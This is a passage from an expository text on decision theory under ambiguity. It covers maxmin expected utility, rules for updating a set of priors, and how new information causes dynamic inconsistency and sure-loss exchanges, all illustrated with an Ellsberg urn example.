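# Dynamic inconsistency and information aversion in ambiguity-averse learning agents

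## Choosing by the worst case over a set of priors

Decision theory usually describes an uncertain agent by a single probability distribution over the ways the world might be and a utility for each outcome. The agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. When evidence arrives, it revises the distribution by Bayes' rule. An ambiguity-averse agent prefers bets with known probabilities to otherwise similar bets with unknown ones, and no single distribution can account for that preference. A widely used model instead gives the agent a set of distributions and ranks each option by its lowest expected utility under any of them.

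The model works well for a choice made once, but it can fail when the agent learns something between making a plan and carrying it out. The agent may then abandon the plan, even though the plan already accounted for that observation (dynamic inconsistency). If it foresees this, it may prefer to decide without free information (information aversion). A small numerical example will illustrate both failures once the model is defined.

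### Risk, ambiguity and the maxmin rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, begin with two urns, each holding 100 balls that are red or black. Urn A holds 50 of each colour, and the subject doesn't know the mix in urn B. A subject wins 100 dollars for correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. People tend not to care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on urn A. If their choices reflected probabilities, red and black from urn B would each have a probability below one half, so the two would add up to less than one. The agent faces risk with urn A, where it knows the odds, and ambiguity with urn B, where it does not.

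The example comes from Ellsberg (1961), *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. The statistician Leonard Savage had shown that an agent obeying his axioms behaves as if it maximised expected utility under one distribution. Ellsberg argued that many reasonable people violate the axioms in such cases and do not wish to obey them, but that their behaviour is still deliberate and orderly. In his account, they act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, though they do not expect the worst.

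Gilboa and Schmeidler turned this into a rule. Their subject has too little information to settle on one prior (a distribution held before the evidence comes in), so it keeps every prior it considers possible. Call this set of priors $P$; some authors call it a credal set. It is convex, which means that it contains every weighted average of its members, and closed, so that a worst member always exists. An act $f$, which can be a bet or a plan, assigns a payoff to each possible state of the world. Its value is

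$$V(f) = \min_{p \in P} E_p[u(f)],$$

where $u$ is utility and $E_p$ the expectation under prior $p$. The agent picks the act with the largest $V$. It maximises a minimum, hence the name maxmin expected utility.

The rule follows from axioms about preferences, most of which ordinary expected utility shares. Two axioms make the difference:

- Certainty-independence concerns mixtures with a constant act $h$, one that pays the same in every state. If the agent prefers $f$ to $g$, it also prefers a mixture of $f$ and $h$ to the same mixture of $g$ and $h$. Ordinary expected utility demands this for every $h$, constant or not.
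- Uncertainty aversion says that if the agent is indifferent between $f$ and $g$, it likes a mixture of the two at least as much as either.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) proved that preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if some utility function and some closed, convex set of priors represent them through $V$. The preferences determine this set uniquely unless the agent is indifferent between all acts.

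A large set $P$ can reflect deep ignorance or strong caution, and the formula does not cleanly separate the two. So even though $P$ is unique, it may not be a record of only what the agent does not know.

### One urn with fixed numbers

The example comes from Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are blue or green. Write $b$ for the chance that a ball drawn at random is blue. The set of priors over red, blue and green is

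$$P = \{(\tfrac{1}{3},\ b,\ \tfrac{2}{3}-b) : \tfrac{1}{6} \le b \le \tfrac{1}{2}\}.$$

The agent allows for 15 to 45 blue balls. The urn's description permits any number from 0 to 60, so the agent is less cautious than it could be, somewhat like Ellsberg's subjects.

The agent picks one bet from each of two menus. A bet is worth one unit of utility if it wins and zero if it loses, so its expected value is its chance of winning.

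| Menu | Bet | Chance of winning | Worst case for the bet | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "red or green" | $1 - b$ | $b = 1/2$ | 1/2 |
| A | "blue or green" | 2/3 | same for every $b$ | 2/3 |
| B | "red" | 1/3 | same for every $b$ | 1/3 |
| B | "blue" | $b$ | $b = 1/6$ | 1/6 |

So the agent chooses "blue or green" from menu A and "red" from menu B, in each case the bet whose odds it knows.

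No single prior yields both choices. Under one prior $p$, a preference for "blue or green" over "red or green" means that

$$p(\text{blue}) + p(\text{green}) > p(\text{red}) + p(\text{green}),$$

and therefore that blue is likelier than red. A preference for "red" over "blue" means that red is likelier than blue. The only difference between the menus is that green wins under both bets in menu A and loses under both in menu B. For an expected-utility agent a payoff that two options have in common cancels out of the comparison. Savage made this one of his axioms, as part of what he called the sure-thing principle.

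For the maxmin agent, the common payoff does not cancel. Adding a win on green to "blue" raises its value from 1/6 to 2/3, a gain of 1/2, but adding it to "red" raises its value only from 1/3 to 1/2, a gain of 1/6. The gain is larger for "blue" because the total number of blue and green balls is known, whereas "red or green" still depends on the unknown number of green balls. The worst prior therefore changes with the bet. The agent values "red or green" as if the urn held 45 blue balls and "blue" as if it held 15, so no single pessimistic prior explains its valuations.

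The same example shows uncertainty aversion. Bets on blue and green are each worth 1/6. Staking half a unit on each pays 1/2 whenever the ball is not red, which is worth 1/3 under every prior in the set. Splitting the stake therefore doubles its value, whereas an expected-utility agent indifferent between the two bets would gain nothing from splitting.

Any range for $b$ that extends both below and above 1/3 produces this pattern. With the full range from 0 to 2/3, the worst-case value of "red or green" drops to 1/3 and that of "blue" to 0, and the agent still makes the same two choices. If the agent were certain that $b = 1/3$, the bets in each menu would tie.

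### Adding an observation

So far the agent chooses once and then sees the ball. The maxmin formula does not specify what the agent will prefer after learning something, and neither does expected utility. As Siniscalchi (2011) notes, a theory of one-off choice needs extra assumptions about preferences at later decision points, and for expected utility the usual one is Bayesian updating.

Suppose that someone draws the ball at time 0 and keeps it hidden. At time 1 the agent hears whether the ball is green, and at time 2 it sees the colour. An information schedule (mathematicians say filtration) is the fixed order in which the agent will learn which events are true. One can write it as a series of ever finer partitions of the states:

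$$F_0 = \{\{R,B,G\}\}, \quad F_1 = \{\{R,B\},\{G\}\}, \quad F_2 = \{\{R\},\{B\},\{G\}\}.$$

At each time, the agent knows which cell of the current partition contains the true state. It also knows the schedule of partitions from the start. Telling it first whether the ball is red would change the schedule, even if the urn and bets stayed the same.

We write $f \succsim g$ when the agent likes $f$ at least as much as $g$ before learning whether event $E$ is true, and $f \succsim_E g$ when it does so after learning that $E$ is true. The second relation is the agent's conditional preference, and theorists usually require it to have two properties.

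**Consequentialism** requires that an agent's preferences after an observation depend only on payoffs that are still possible. If $f$ and $g$ have equal payoffs in each state in $E$, the agent must be indifferent between them once it has learned $E$. Its preferences can no longer depend on off-event payoffs (what its plan would have earned had $E$ not occurred) or on options it turned down earlier.

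**Dynamic consistency** requires that the best plan beforehand remain best after each observation it provided for. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) gives the formulation closest to this idea. If an agent chose the plan $g$ from a menu $M$ and then learns $E$, the agent must still have $g \succsim_E f$ for every $f$ in $M$ that pays the same as $g$ outside $E$.

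The restriction to plans that agree outside $E$ matters. An agent with a fixed budget spreads it over several bets, and once it learns $E$ it will wish it had staked everything on $E$. This wish doesn't make the agent inconsistent, because staking everything on $E$ would have meant giving up what its other bets would pay if $E$ didn't occur.

Epstein and Schneider use a stronger condition, under which later preferences constrain earlier ones. If the agent will like $f$ at least as much as $g$ whatever it observes next, it must like $f$ at least as much now. It must like $f$ strictly more now if it would do so after some observation that it does not rule out. Given consequentialism, this implies Hanany and Klibanoff's condition. Suppose the agent would switch from $g$ to $f$ after seeing $E$, and the two give the same outcomes if $E$ does not occur. Then $f$ is better after one observation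 and no worse after any other, so the agent should have chosen $f$ from the beginning.

The two requirements are attractive together because they form the basis of backward induction (Galanis, 2021). The agent can solve its last choice first, in isolation, then the choice before it, and trust that it will carry out the resulting plan.

### One prior satisfies both conditions

An expected-utility agent that updates a single prior by Bayes' rule satisfies both conditions. The link is an identity that holds for any prior $p$ and any event $E$ with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, where $E^c$ stands for "not $E$":

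$$E_p[f] = p(E)\,E_p[f \mid E] + p(E^c)\,E_p[f \mid E^c].$$

Improving a plan in the case where $E$ occurs, while leaving the rest alone, always improves the whole plan. Epstein and Schneider also state the converse, that an expected-utility agent is dynamically consistent only if it updates by Bayes' rule. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, formally proves the relation between dynamic consistency, expected utility and Bayesian updating. This relation is a large part of the case for Bayes' rule.

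With a set of priors, the two conditions generally conflict. Hanany and Klibanoff show this with a pair of menus like A and B, using an urn with other colours and numbers. Suppose the agent learns that the ball is not green. Both menus now offer the same choice between a unit if the ball is red and a unit if it is blue. Consequentialism requires the agent to rank those two bets the same way in both menus, but dynamic consistency requires it to stay with blue in menu A and red in menu B, as it strictly preferred beforehand. The agent cannot do both, regardless of how it revises its priors.

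Hanany and Klibanoff report a general result from earlier work that adds a third condition, reduction, which means that the agent cares only about which payoff a plan yields in which state, not about the shape of the decision tree. Under standard background assumptions, an agent that satisfies consequentialism, reduction and some version of dynamic consistency must generally maximize expected utility and update by Bayes' rule. However, if dynamic consistency is required only along a single information schedule, certain sets of priors satisfy all three conditions. The set in the urn example does not satisfy them for the schedule above.

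Which condition an agent breaks depends on how it updates its set of priors. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence about people. Its 157 subjects could win 10 euros by betting on the colour of a card from a bag of 200, with 66 red cards and 134 that were blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Odd and even cards had the same mix of colours. Before hearing whether the card was odd or even, a subject could bet on blue for odd and yellow for even. This bet had a 67 in 200 chance of winning whatever the mix, slightly better than the 66 in 200 for red. Once the subject heard "odd", the bet could win only if the card was blue, and the chance of that was unknown, so an ambiguity-averse subject who considered only what was still possible would switch to red.

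About a third of the subjects were ambiguity-averse. Most of these satisfied consequentialism but violated dynamic consistency, and violations of dynamic consistency were about twice as common as violations of consequentialism. Another 42% were ambiguity-neutral, and about two thirds of them satisfied both conditions, much as the theory predicts. The test of consequentialism compares bets on two bags filled by different people, so a subject who trusted one of those people less could fail it for reasons unrelated to updating. The results also describe only what people tend to do, so they don't establish which of the two conditions an agent would be better off keeping.

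## Rules for updating a set of priors

An updating rule takes a set of priors $P$ and an observed event $E$, and returns the set of distributions $P_E$ that the agent uses from then on. Under most rules, the agent chooses which members of $P$ to keep, then applies Bayes' rule to each of those. The agent then ranks its options by their worst expected value over $P_E$. Every distribution in $P_E$ gives $E$ probability one, so the agent satisfies consequentialism but is generally not dynamically consistent.

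The rules disagree mainly about the first step, and the disagreement matters only if some priors give $E$ a higher probability than others. This is true in the urn example, where a prior that gives blue probability $b$ gives "not green" probability $\tfrac{1}{3} + b$, which ranges from 1/2 (15 blue balls) to 5/6 (45 blue balls). An agent that hears "not green" therefore has some evidence that the urn holds many blue balls, and it must decide whether to count that evidence against any of its priors.

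### Keeping every prior

Under full Bayesian updating the agent keeps them all:

$$P_E = \{p(\cdot \mid E) : p \in P\}.$$

After "not green", the prior with parameter $b$ gives

$$p(\text{red} \mid E) = \frac{1/3}{1/3 + b}, \qquad p(\text{blue} \mid E) = \frac{b}{1/3 + b}.$$

As $b$ rises from 1/6 to 1/2, the probability of red falls from 2/3 to 2/5 and the probability of blue rises from 1/3 to 3/5. The agent values each bet at its lowest probability of winning, which is 2/5 for red and 1/3 for blue, so it prefers to bet on red.

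*A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires, 2002) derives this rule from preferences. It assumes that the agent follows the maxmin rule before and after the observation, satisfies consequentialism, and keeps the same tastes. Under the key axiom, if the agent is indifferent between an act $f$ and a sure payoff $y$ after learning $E$, then beforehand it must be indifferent between $y$ and a plan that pays $f$ if $E$ occurs and $y$ if it doesn't. Provided every prior gives $E$ a positive probability, the axiom holds if and only if the agent applies Bayes' rule to all its priors.

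To see why, take utility as the unit of payoff. Under a prior $p$ the plan is worth

$$p(E)\,E_p[f \mid E] + (1 - p(E))\,y,$$

which is below $y$ only if $E_p[f \mid E]$ is below $y$. So the plan's worst case equals $y$ exactly when the lowest conditional expectation over all the priors equals $y$, however likely each prior made $E$. In the urn, full updating values blue at 1/3 after "not green". A plan that pays 1 on blue, nothing on red and 1/3 on green is also worth 1/3 beforehand, as the axiom requires. An agent that valued blue at 3/5 afterwards would violate it, because the plan with 3/5 on green is worth only 7/15 beforehand.

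### Keeping the priors that fit best

Maximum-likelihood updating does value blue at 3/5. The agent keeps only the priors that gave the observed event its highest probability:

$$P_E = \{p(\cdot \mid E) : p \in P,\ p(E) = \max_{q \in P} q(E)\}.$$

Only the prior with $b = 1/2$ remains after the agent learns "not green". Red now has a probability of exactly 2/5 and blue exactly 3/5, so the agent prefers blue. Full updating led it to prefer red, so each rule reverses one of the two choices the agent made from menus A and B beforehand.

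The Dempster-Shafer rule comes from a theory of evidence that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. It works directly with lower probabilities. Write $v(A)$ for the lowest probability that any prior in $P$ gives to $A$. After $E$, the new lower probability is

$$v(A \mid E) = \frac{v(A \cup E^c) - v(E^c)}{1 - v(E^c)}.$$

In the urn, green has lower probability 1/6, "red or green" 1/2 and "blue or green" 2/3. Hence

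$$v(\text{red} \mid E) = \frac{1/2 - 1/6}{5/6} = \frac{2}{5}, \qquad v(\text{blue} \mid E) = \frac{2/3 - 1/6}{5/6} = \frac{3}{5}.$$

These add up to one, so no ambiguity remains, and the numbers match those from maximum likelihood.

The lower probabilities can be split into weights. Red has weight 1/3, blue and green have 1/6 each, and the remaining 1/3 belongs to "blue or green", undivided. An event's lower probability is the sum of the weights that lie wholly inside it. Once the agent learns that the ball is not green, the rule transfers the undivided 1/3 to blue. Blue then has 1/2 and red has 1/3, which rescale to 3/5 and 2/5. Lower probabilities that split into non-negative weights in this way are called belief functions, and they are exactly the ones Dempster and Shafer's theory covers. Kajii and Ui (2004), in *Dempster-Shafer Updating and Additivity of the Core*, use such a decomposition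 to give a simple proof that the two rules agree for all belief functions.

In 1993 Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that the rules agree whenever $P$ is the core of a convex capacity. A capacity $v$ assigns each event a number between 0 and 1 that is at least as large as the number for any event it contains. These numbers need not add up as probabilities do. The capacity is convex if $v(A \cup B) + v(A \cap B) \ge v(A) + v(B)$ for all events $A$ and $B$. Its core is the set of distributions $p$ with $p(A) \ge v(A)$ for every event $A$.

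The formula then follows in a few steps. Maximum likelihood keeps the priors that make $E^c$ as unlikely as possible, so each survivor has $p(E^c) = v(E^c)$. For an event $A$ inside $E$,

$$p(A) = p(A \cup E^c) - p(E^c).$$

Because $E^c$ is part of $A \cup E^c$, convexity guarantees that some prior in the core gives both events their lowest probabilities at once. The lowest value of $p(A)$ among the surviving priors is therefore $v(A \cup E^c) - v(E^c)$, and dividing by $p(E) = 1 - v(E^c)$ gives the Dempster-Shafer formula.

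Maximum likelihood and the Dempster-Shafer formula can disagree when a set of priors fails this condition. *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (Cheng, 2021) gives an example, a triangle of priors over three states. One corner gives every state probability 1/3. The other two corners give the third state 1/2, and one puts the remaining 1/2 on the first state while the other puts it on the second. If the agent learns that the third state is false, maximum likelihood keeps only the corner with equal probabilities and gives the two remaining states 1/2 each. The Dempster-Shafer formula gives each a lower probability of only 1/4. The formula uses only the lowest probability of each event, so it gives the same result for the triangle as for a larger set of priors with the same lowest probabilities.

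### Rules in between

Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, proposes that the agent discard only the priors that fitted badly. A prior survives if

$$p(E) \ge \rho(E) \max_{q \in P} q(E),$$

where $\rho(E)$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. At 0 this is full updating and at 1 it is maximum likelihood. In the urn a threshold of 4/5 requires $\tfrac{1}{3} + b \ge \tfrac{2}{3}$, so the agent keeps the priors with $b$ between 1/3 and 1/2. Red then lies between 2/5 and 1/2, and blue between 1/2 and 3/5. The threshold may differ from event to event, so that an agent can draw weaker conclusions from a source it trusts less.

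Keeping an intermediate set of priors can lead to a different ranking of bets than either full updating or maximum likelihood. In another of Kovach's urn examples, once yellow is ruled out, the probability of red is between 1/4 and 3/4 under full updating and 1/2 under maximum likelihood, so bets on red and blue tie under both rules. With a threshold of 1/2, the probability of red is between 3/10 and 3/4, so a bet on red is worth 3/10 and a bet on blue only 1/4.

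Cheng takes a different route with relative maximum likelihood. Let $P^*(E)$ be the priors that maximum likelihood would keep. The agent applies Bayes' rule to

$$\alpha P^*(E) + (1 - \alpha) P,$$

which is the original set shrunk towards its best-fitting members, by an amount $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In the urn $\alpha = 1/2$ again leaves $b$ between 1/3 and 1/2. The urn's priors lie along a line, so every degree of shrinking there corresponds to some threshold. Sets with more dimensions separate the two rules. Kovach objects that shrinking can then discard a prior that gave the event probability 32/40 and keep one that gave it 26/40.

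Shrinking is useful mostly because it is convenient. Many economic models assume full updating, and varying the single parameter $\alpha$ shows how much their results depend on that assumption. Cheng applies this to a model of persuasion in which a sender benefits from giving the receiver deliberately ambiguous information. If the receiver leans even slightly towards maximum likelihood, that scheme does worse than the best unambiguous one. The sender can avoid this by making each message equally likely under every possible way of generating the messages. The receiver then has no grounds for discarding any prior, and every value of $\alpha$ gives the same behaviour.

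All the rules so far reduce to ordinary Bayesian updating when the agent starts with one prior. Hill (2022), in *Updating confidence in beliefs*, considers this a mistake when something very surprising happens. His agent has a nested family of sets of priors. Smaller sets represent precise beliefs held with low confidence, and larger sets represent vaguer beliefs held with more confidence. The agent uses the larger sets when more is at stake. After observing $E$, it discards the priors at each confidence level that gave $E$ less than a minimum probability, which is lower at higher levels. If no prior survives at some level, the agent drops that level and relies on the next one up.

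Hill's example is an investor with one model of the stock market and one set of parameter values, who has more confidence in the parameters than in the model. The minimum probabilities are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001 for low, medium and high confidence. In a financial crisis, the favoured model may have given events a probability below 0.05. The investor then keeps the parameters but considers several models, and so has several distributions instead of one. Under the other rules, the investor would have to keep the failed model. Hill's rule is more flexible, but the agent needs a ranking of its beliefs by confidence and a schedule of minimum probabilities. The schedule presumably has to vary with the event, because any sufficiently detailed observation is improbable under every model.

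*Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2018) develops proxy updating for belief functions. The agent splits each undivided weight equally among its states before applying Bayes' rule. In the urn, half of the undivided 1/3 goes to blue and half to green, so every colour has 1/3, and "not green" leaves red and blue at 1/2 each. The rule is meant to ensure that not all news can be bad news, meaning that if a bet would be worth at most $c$ after every possible observation, it is worth at most $c$ now. Full updating and Dempster-Shafer both violate this condition.

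The equal split depends on how one lists the states. If green balls came in two shades and the agent listed these separately, blue would receive a third of the undivided weight. Blue's probability after "not green" would then drop from 1/2 to 5/11, although the agent had learned nothing new about blue or red. Gul and Pesendorfer adopt equal shares as a symmetry condition and note that unequal shares would also meet their other requirements.

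| Rule, after "not green" | Values of $b$ kept | Red | Blue | Preferred bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian | 1/6 to 1/2 | 2/5 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 3/5 | red |
| Maximum likelihood, Dempster-Shafer | 1/2 | 2/5 | 3/5 | blue |
| Partial Bayesian, threshold 4/5 | 1/3 to 1/2 | 2/5 to 1/2 | 1/2 to 3/5 | blue |
| Relative maximum likelihood, $\alpha = 1/2$ | 1/3 to 1/2 | 2/5 to 1/2 | 1/2 to 3/5 | blue |
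| Proxy | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | tie |

### Whether to discard priors at all

An urn with 45 blue balls has 75 balls that are not green, and one with 15 blue balls has 45, so observing "not green" favours the first urn over the second by only 5 to 3. Under maximum likelihood updating, the agent nevertheless keeps only the first urn. It discards even the urn with 44 blue balls, where the observation had a 74 in 90 chance instead of 75 in 90. An agent that couldn't settle on a prior before the draw is therefore certain of the urn's exact contents after one observation.

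Full updating has the opposite problem, because it keeps even priors that fit the data poorly. Hill considers a venture capitalist who knows nothing about a new kind of drug and allows for any cure rate between 0 and 1. Suppose that each of her priors fixes a cure rate and treats patients as independent, and that 75 of 100 patients in a trial recover. Bayes' rule doesn't change a rate that a prior treats as certain, so after full updating she still allows for anything between 0 and 1. Maximum likelihood updating leaves her with only one rate, 0.75. Hill finds neither result reasonable. He thinks the trial warrants high confidence that the rate is at least 0.25 and more limited confidence that it is at least 0.60.

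Pires concedes that one could call full updating extreme, since the agent keeps using priors that made the observation very improbable. She replies that a maxmin agent is likely to be conservative and would reject a prior only if it were sure the prior could not be true. This is a reason to keep a prior as a possibility, but it is less clear why a prior that has predicted badly should still determine an option's value on its own whenever it is the worst case.

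Whether an agent should discard priors depends on what the set represents. If each prior is a hypothesis about the urn, evidence can count for or against it, and an agent that never discards any is wasting information. But the set may also express the agent's caution, and a colour drawn from an urn is no reason to become less cautious. Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey's result on neo-additive capacities, which allow for optimism as well as pessimism, fits this second interpretation. Only the generalised Bayesian rule, the counterpart of full updating for capacities, preserves the agent's relative optimism. The other two rules they consider, one of them Dempster-Shafer, make the agent either fully optimistic or fully pessimistic.

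Discarding priors also makes the order of the evidence matter. Kovach gives an example with four states and the priors

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4},\ \tfrac{1}{4} - \beta,\ \tfrac{1}{4} + 2\beta,\ \tfrac{1}{4} - \beta\right), \qquad 0 \le \beta \le \tfrac{1}{8}.$$

A maximum-likelihood agent that learns at once that the state is 1 or 2 keeps only the prior with $\beta = 0$ and gives each state probability 1/2. If it first learns only that the state is not 4, it keeps only the prior with $\beta = 1/8$. When it then learns that the state is not 3 either, it can't recover the priors it discarded, so it gives state 1 probability 2/3 and state 2 probability 1/3, even though it has the same information as in the first case. A partial Bayesian agent's beliefs can also depend on whether information arrives all at once or in stages. Full updating is the only case of Kovach's rule that is guaranteed to avoid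 this.

Evidence of unknown reliability causes problems for both standard rules. In a set-up from Cheng, the agent knows the prior probabilities of two states but not how accurate its signal is. Suppose the first state has probability 0.6 and the signal is right either 90% of the time or 50% of the time (making it uninformative). A signal for the first state is more likely if the source is accurate, so a maximum-likelihood agent treats the source as 90% accurate and raises the probability to about 0.93. A signal for the second state is more likely if the source is uninformative, so the agent ignores it and stays at 0.6, which means it updates only on evidence for the state it already thought more likely.

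A fully updating agent has a different bias. It treats favourable evidence as uninformative and unfavourable evidence as reliable, whichever state it has bet on. The probability of the first state lies between 0.6 and 0.93 after a signal for that state, and between 0.14 and 0.6 after a signal for the second. The agent therefore values a bet on the first state at 0.6 after a favourable signal and at 0.14 after an unfavourable one.

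Lin and Payró (2024), in *Updating Under Imprecise Information*, discuss a similar case, in which a policy-maker has a study of doubtful quality, and argue that the rationale for either rule is not entirely clear. They object that maximum likelihood selects a prior and a source of information together, so a source can be kept because it fits one prior extremely well, even if it fits another very badly. They suggest that an agent may prefer sources that are reasonably likely under all its priors. These examples don't settle which rule to use, but they count heavily against maximum likelihood in its pure form. Full updating gives the same result whatever order the information arrives in and needs no threshold, but an agent that uses it will learn very little about which of its priors are right.

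### What people do

An experiment with the urn could also show which rule people follow. After "not green", an ambiguity-averse subject who updates fully should bet on red, and one who follows maximum likelihood should bet on blue. *An Experimental Study of Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Cohen, Gilboa and colleagues, 1999) used Ellsberg's framework to test which of the two rules better describes behaviour. The bag of cards that Bleichrodt and colleagues used can't distinguish the rules, because "odd" was equally likely under every mix of colours, so a maximum-likelihood agent would also have kept every prior.

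People may not follow any one rule. Cheng cites a 2021 experiment by Yucheng Liang in which subjects seem to discard priors to different degrees after different events, and therefore lets $\alpha$ vary with the event. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* rejects the hypothesis of Bayesian updating for more than half of its subjects. It sorts the subjects who depart from expected utility into resolute, naïve and sophisticated types, according to which of the two conditions they violate and whether they do so as part of a conscious plan.

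Some violations of dynamic consistency and consequentialism may have little to do with ambiguity. *Conservative Updating* (Kovach, 2021) describes a 2012 Ellsberg-style experiment by Dominiak and colleagues in which ambiguity-neutral subjects committed such violations, though less often than ambiguity-averse subjects. Subjects also reported less confidence in their choices after receiving information, and confidence fell most among those who violated both conditions. The rules in this section all assume consequentialism, so they cannot describe subjects who violate it.

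## How new information reverses an earlier plan

Suppose the agent chooses a bet from menu A, then learns whether the ball is green and may change its bet. Before learning this, it prefers "blue or green" to "red or green" and plans to keep that bet whatever it learns. If it applies Bayes' rule to every prior, its valuations change as follows.

| | "Red or green" | "Blue or green" | Preferred bet |
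|---|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 1/2 | 2/3 | "blue or green" |
| After "green" | 1 | 1 | tie |
| After "not green" | 2/5 | 1/3 | "red or green" |

After hearing "not green", the agent abandons its plan, even though it knew from the start that it might receive this news and the bets' payoffs have not changed.

The reversal is starker if "red or green" pays 1.1 instead of 1 when the ball is green. Before the announcement, this bet is worth about 0.52, still well below the other bet's 2/3. But the agent will prefer it after either announcement, by 1.1 to 1 after "green" and by 2/5 to 1/3 after "not green". The agent therefore turns down a bet it is certain to wish it had taken. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, object to regret of this kind and treat dynamic consistency as fundamentally a matter of rationality.

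In one example, climate scientists advise a government on two policies. The scientists agree that climate sensitivity (the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) has a one-third chance of being low, but they can't say how the remaining two-thirds divides between medium and high. The first policy succeeds if sensitivity is low or high, and the second if it is medium or high. A government that judges each policy by its most pessimistic adviser's estimate picks the second, which every adviser gives a two-thirds chance of success. If the government then learns that sensitivity is not high, it switches to the first.

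### Green balls as a hedge

The cause is easiest to see by counting balls in the two most extreme urns that the agent allows for.

| | 15 blue balls | 45 blue balls |
|---|---|---|
| Green balls | 45 | 15 |
| "Blue or green" wins | 60 of 90 | 60 of 90 |
| "Blue or green" wins, given "not green" | 15 of 45 | 45 of 75 |
| "Red or green" wins | 75 of 90 | 45 of 90 |
| "Red or green" wins, given "not green" | 30 of 45 | 30 of 75 |

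Before the agent learns anything about the drawn ball, a bet on "blue or green" has known odds, because each missing blue ball means one more green ball, which also wins. Once the agent learns that the ball is not green, only blue can win, and the odds are unknown because the agent doesn't know how many balls are blue.

In terms of the priors, the chance that "blue or green" wins is

$$\underbrace{\left(\tfrac{1}{3}+b\right)}_{\text{not green}} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{b}{\tfrac{1}{3}+b}}_{\text{blue, given not green}} + \underbrace{\left(\tfrac{2}{3}-b\right)}_{\text{green}} = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

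A low $b$ makes the bet less likely to win if the ball is not green, but it also makes green more likely. Before the announcement, the agent has to use the same $b$ in every term, so the two effects cancel. Afterwards, only the middle fraction matters, and the agent evaluates it at $b = 1/6$, the prior under which "not green" was least likely. An expected-utility agent also rules out the green balls, but it uses the same $b$ before and after the announcement, so its ranking of the two bets stays the same.

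### Why changing the update rule does not help

A maximum-likelihood agent prefers blue to red after learning "not green". It therefore still chooses "blue or green" in menu A, as planned, but abandons its plan to bet on red in menu B.

Asano and Kojima (2018), in *Consequentialism and Dynamic Consistency in Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, explain why the failure moves in this way. They work with capacities and compare the Dempster-Shafer rule, which agrees with maximum likelihood in the urn, with what they call the naive Bayes rule. Under that rule the agent divides lower probabilities as if they were ordinary ones:

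$$v(A \mid E) = \frac{v(A \cap E)}{v(E)}.$$

In the urn example, this gives red a probability of 2/3 and blue 1/3 once the agent learns that the ball is not green. The agent then keeps its choice of red in menu B but abandons its choice of "blue or green" in menu A.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms for the two rules explain the difference. After learning $E$, a Dempster-Shafer agent ranks bets as it would have ranked them beforehand if each had paid the best possible prize outside $E$. A naive Bayes agent ranks them as if each had paid the worst. Green pays the best prize in menu A and the worst in menu B, so the Dempster-Shafer agent in effect applies its earlier ranking from menu A to both menus, and the naive Bayes agent applies its earlier ranking from menu B. Asano and Kojima show that a limited form of dynamic consistency, together with consequentialism, characterises each rule. For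 Dempster-Shafer, the agent must keep its ranking of two plans if they differ only in states where neither plan pays more than its lowest payoff outside $E$.

Full Bayesian updating can fail in either menu, depending on the set of priors. If the agent allowed for 25 to 45 blue balls instead of 15 to 45, its original choices from both menus would not change. But after learning "not green", it would value red at 30/75, or 2/5, and blue at 25/55, or 5/11. It would then keep its plan in menu A and reverse the one in menu B. With a lower limit of exactly 20 blue balls, the two bets happen to tie at 2/5, so the agent has no reason to leave either plan.

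### Turning the reversal into a sure loss

An agent that changes its ranking can end up paying for the change. Suppose it updates fully and already holds "red or green". A broker offers to exchange this for "blue or green" for a fee of 0.10, in the same units as the prizes. The exchange raises the value of the agent's bet by 1/6, so the agent accepts. If the announcement is "not green", the broker offers to reverse the exchange for 0.05. "Red or green" is now worth 1/15 more than "blue or green", so the agent accepts again. If the announcement is "green", both bets win and there is no second exchange.

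| Ball | Payoff from keeping "red or green" | Payoff after the exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Blue | 0.00 | −0.15 |
| Green | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The agent is worse off in every state than if it had ignored the broker. The broker gains 0.10 or 0.15, takes no risk, and needs no information that the agent lacks.

A maximum-likelihood agent has the same problem in menu B. If it starts with a bet on blue, it will pay up to 1/6 to exchange it for a bet on red. After learning "not green", it will pay up to 1/5 to switch back to blue. It then holds its original bet but has paid the same two fees, so it is worse off whatever the colour of the ball.

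Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, set up a similar trap with only one fee. Their agent pays a small amount for the chance to hold the bet with known odds, then switches away from it for free once it learns more. It ends up with the bet it could have had at the start, but has lost the fee. The agent loses money even without the second fee that the broker above charges, because it wants to make the second exchange anyway.

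### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

The broker's profit depends on the agent failing to foresee its own change of mind. The agent's preferences before and after the announcement don't determine whether it will foresee this. Epstein and Schneider point out that a theory without dynamic consistency can't explain behaviour without an added assumption about how the agent's earlier and later selves resolve their conflict. Theorists usually consider three such assumptions.

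A **naive** agent picks the plan that looks best now and assumes it will carry that plan out. It pays the broker 0.10 because "blue or green" is worth about 0.57 to it after the fee, compared with 0.50 for the bet it holds. When it hears "not green", it revalues the bets and pays to reverse the exchange.

A **sophisticated** agent predicts what it will prefer after each announcement, treats those later choices as fixed, and solves the problem by backward induction. It foresees that the first exchange would leave it with the payoffs in the right-hand column of the table above, so it declines and keeps "red or green", and the broker gets nothing. But it also gives up the plan it likes best, only because it knows it wouldn't carry that plan out. It would pay up to 1/15 for a way to commit to the plan, and not hearing the announcement would work just as well.

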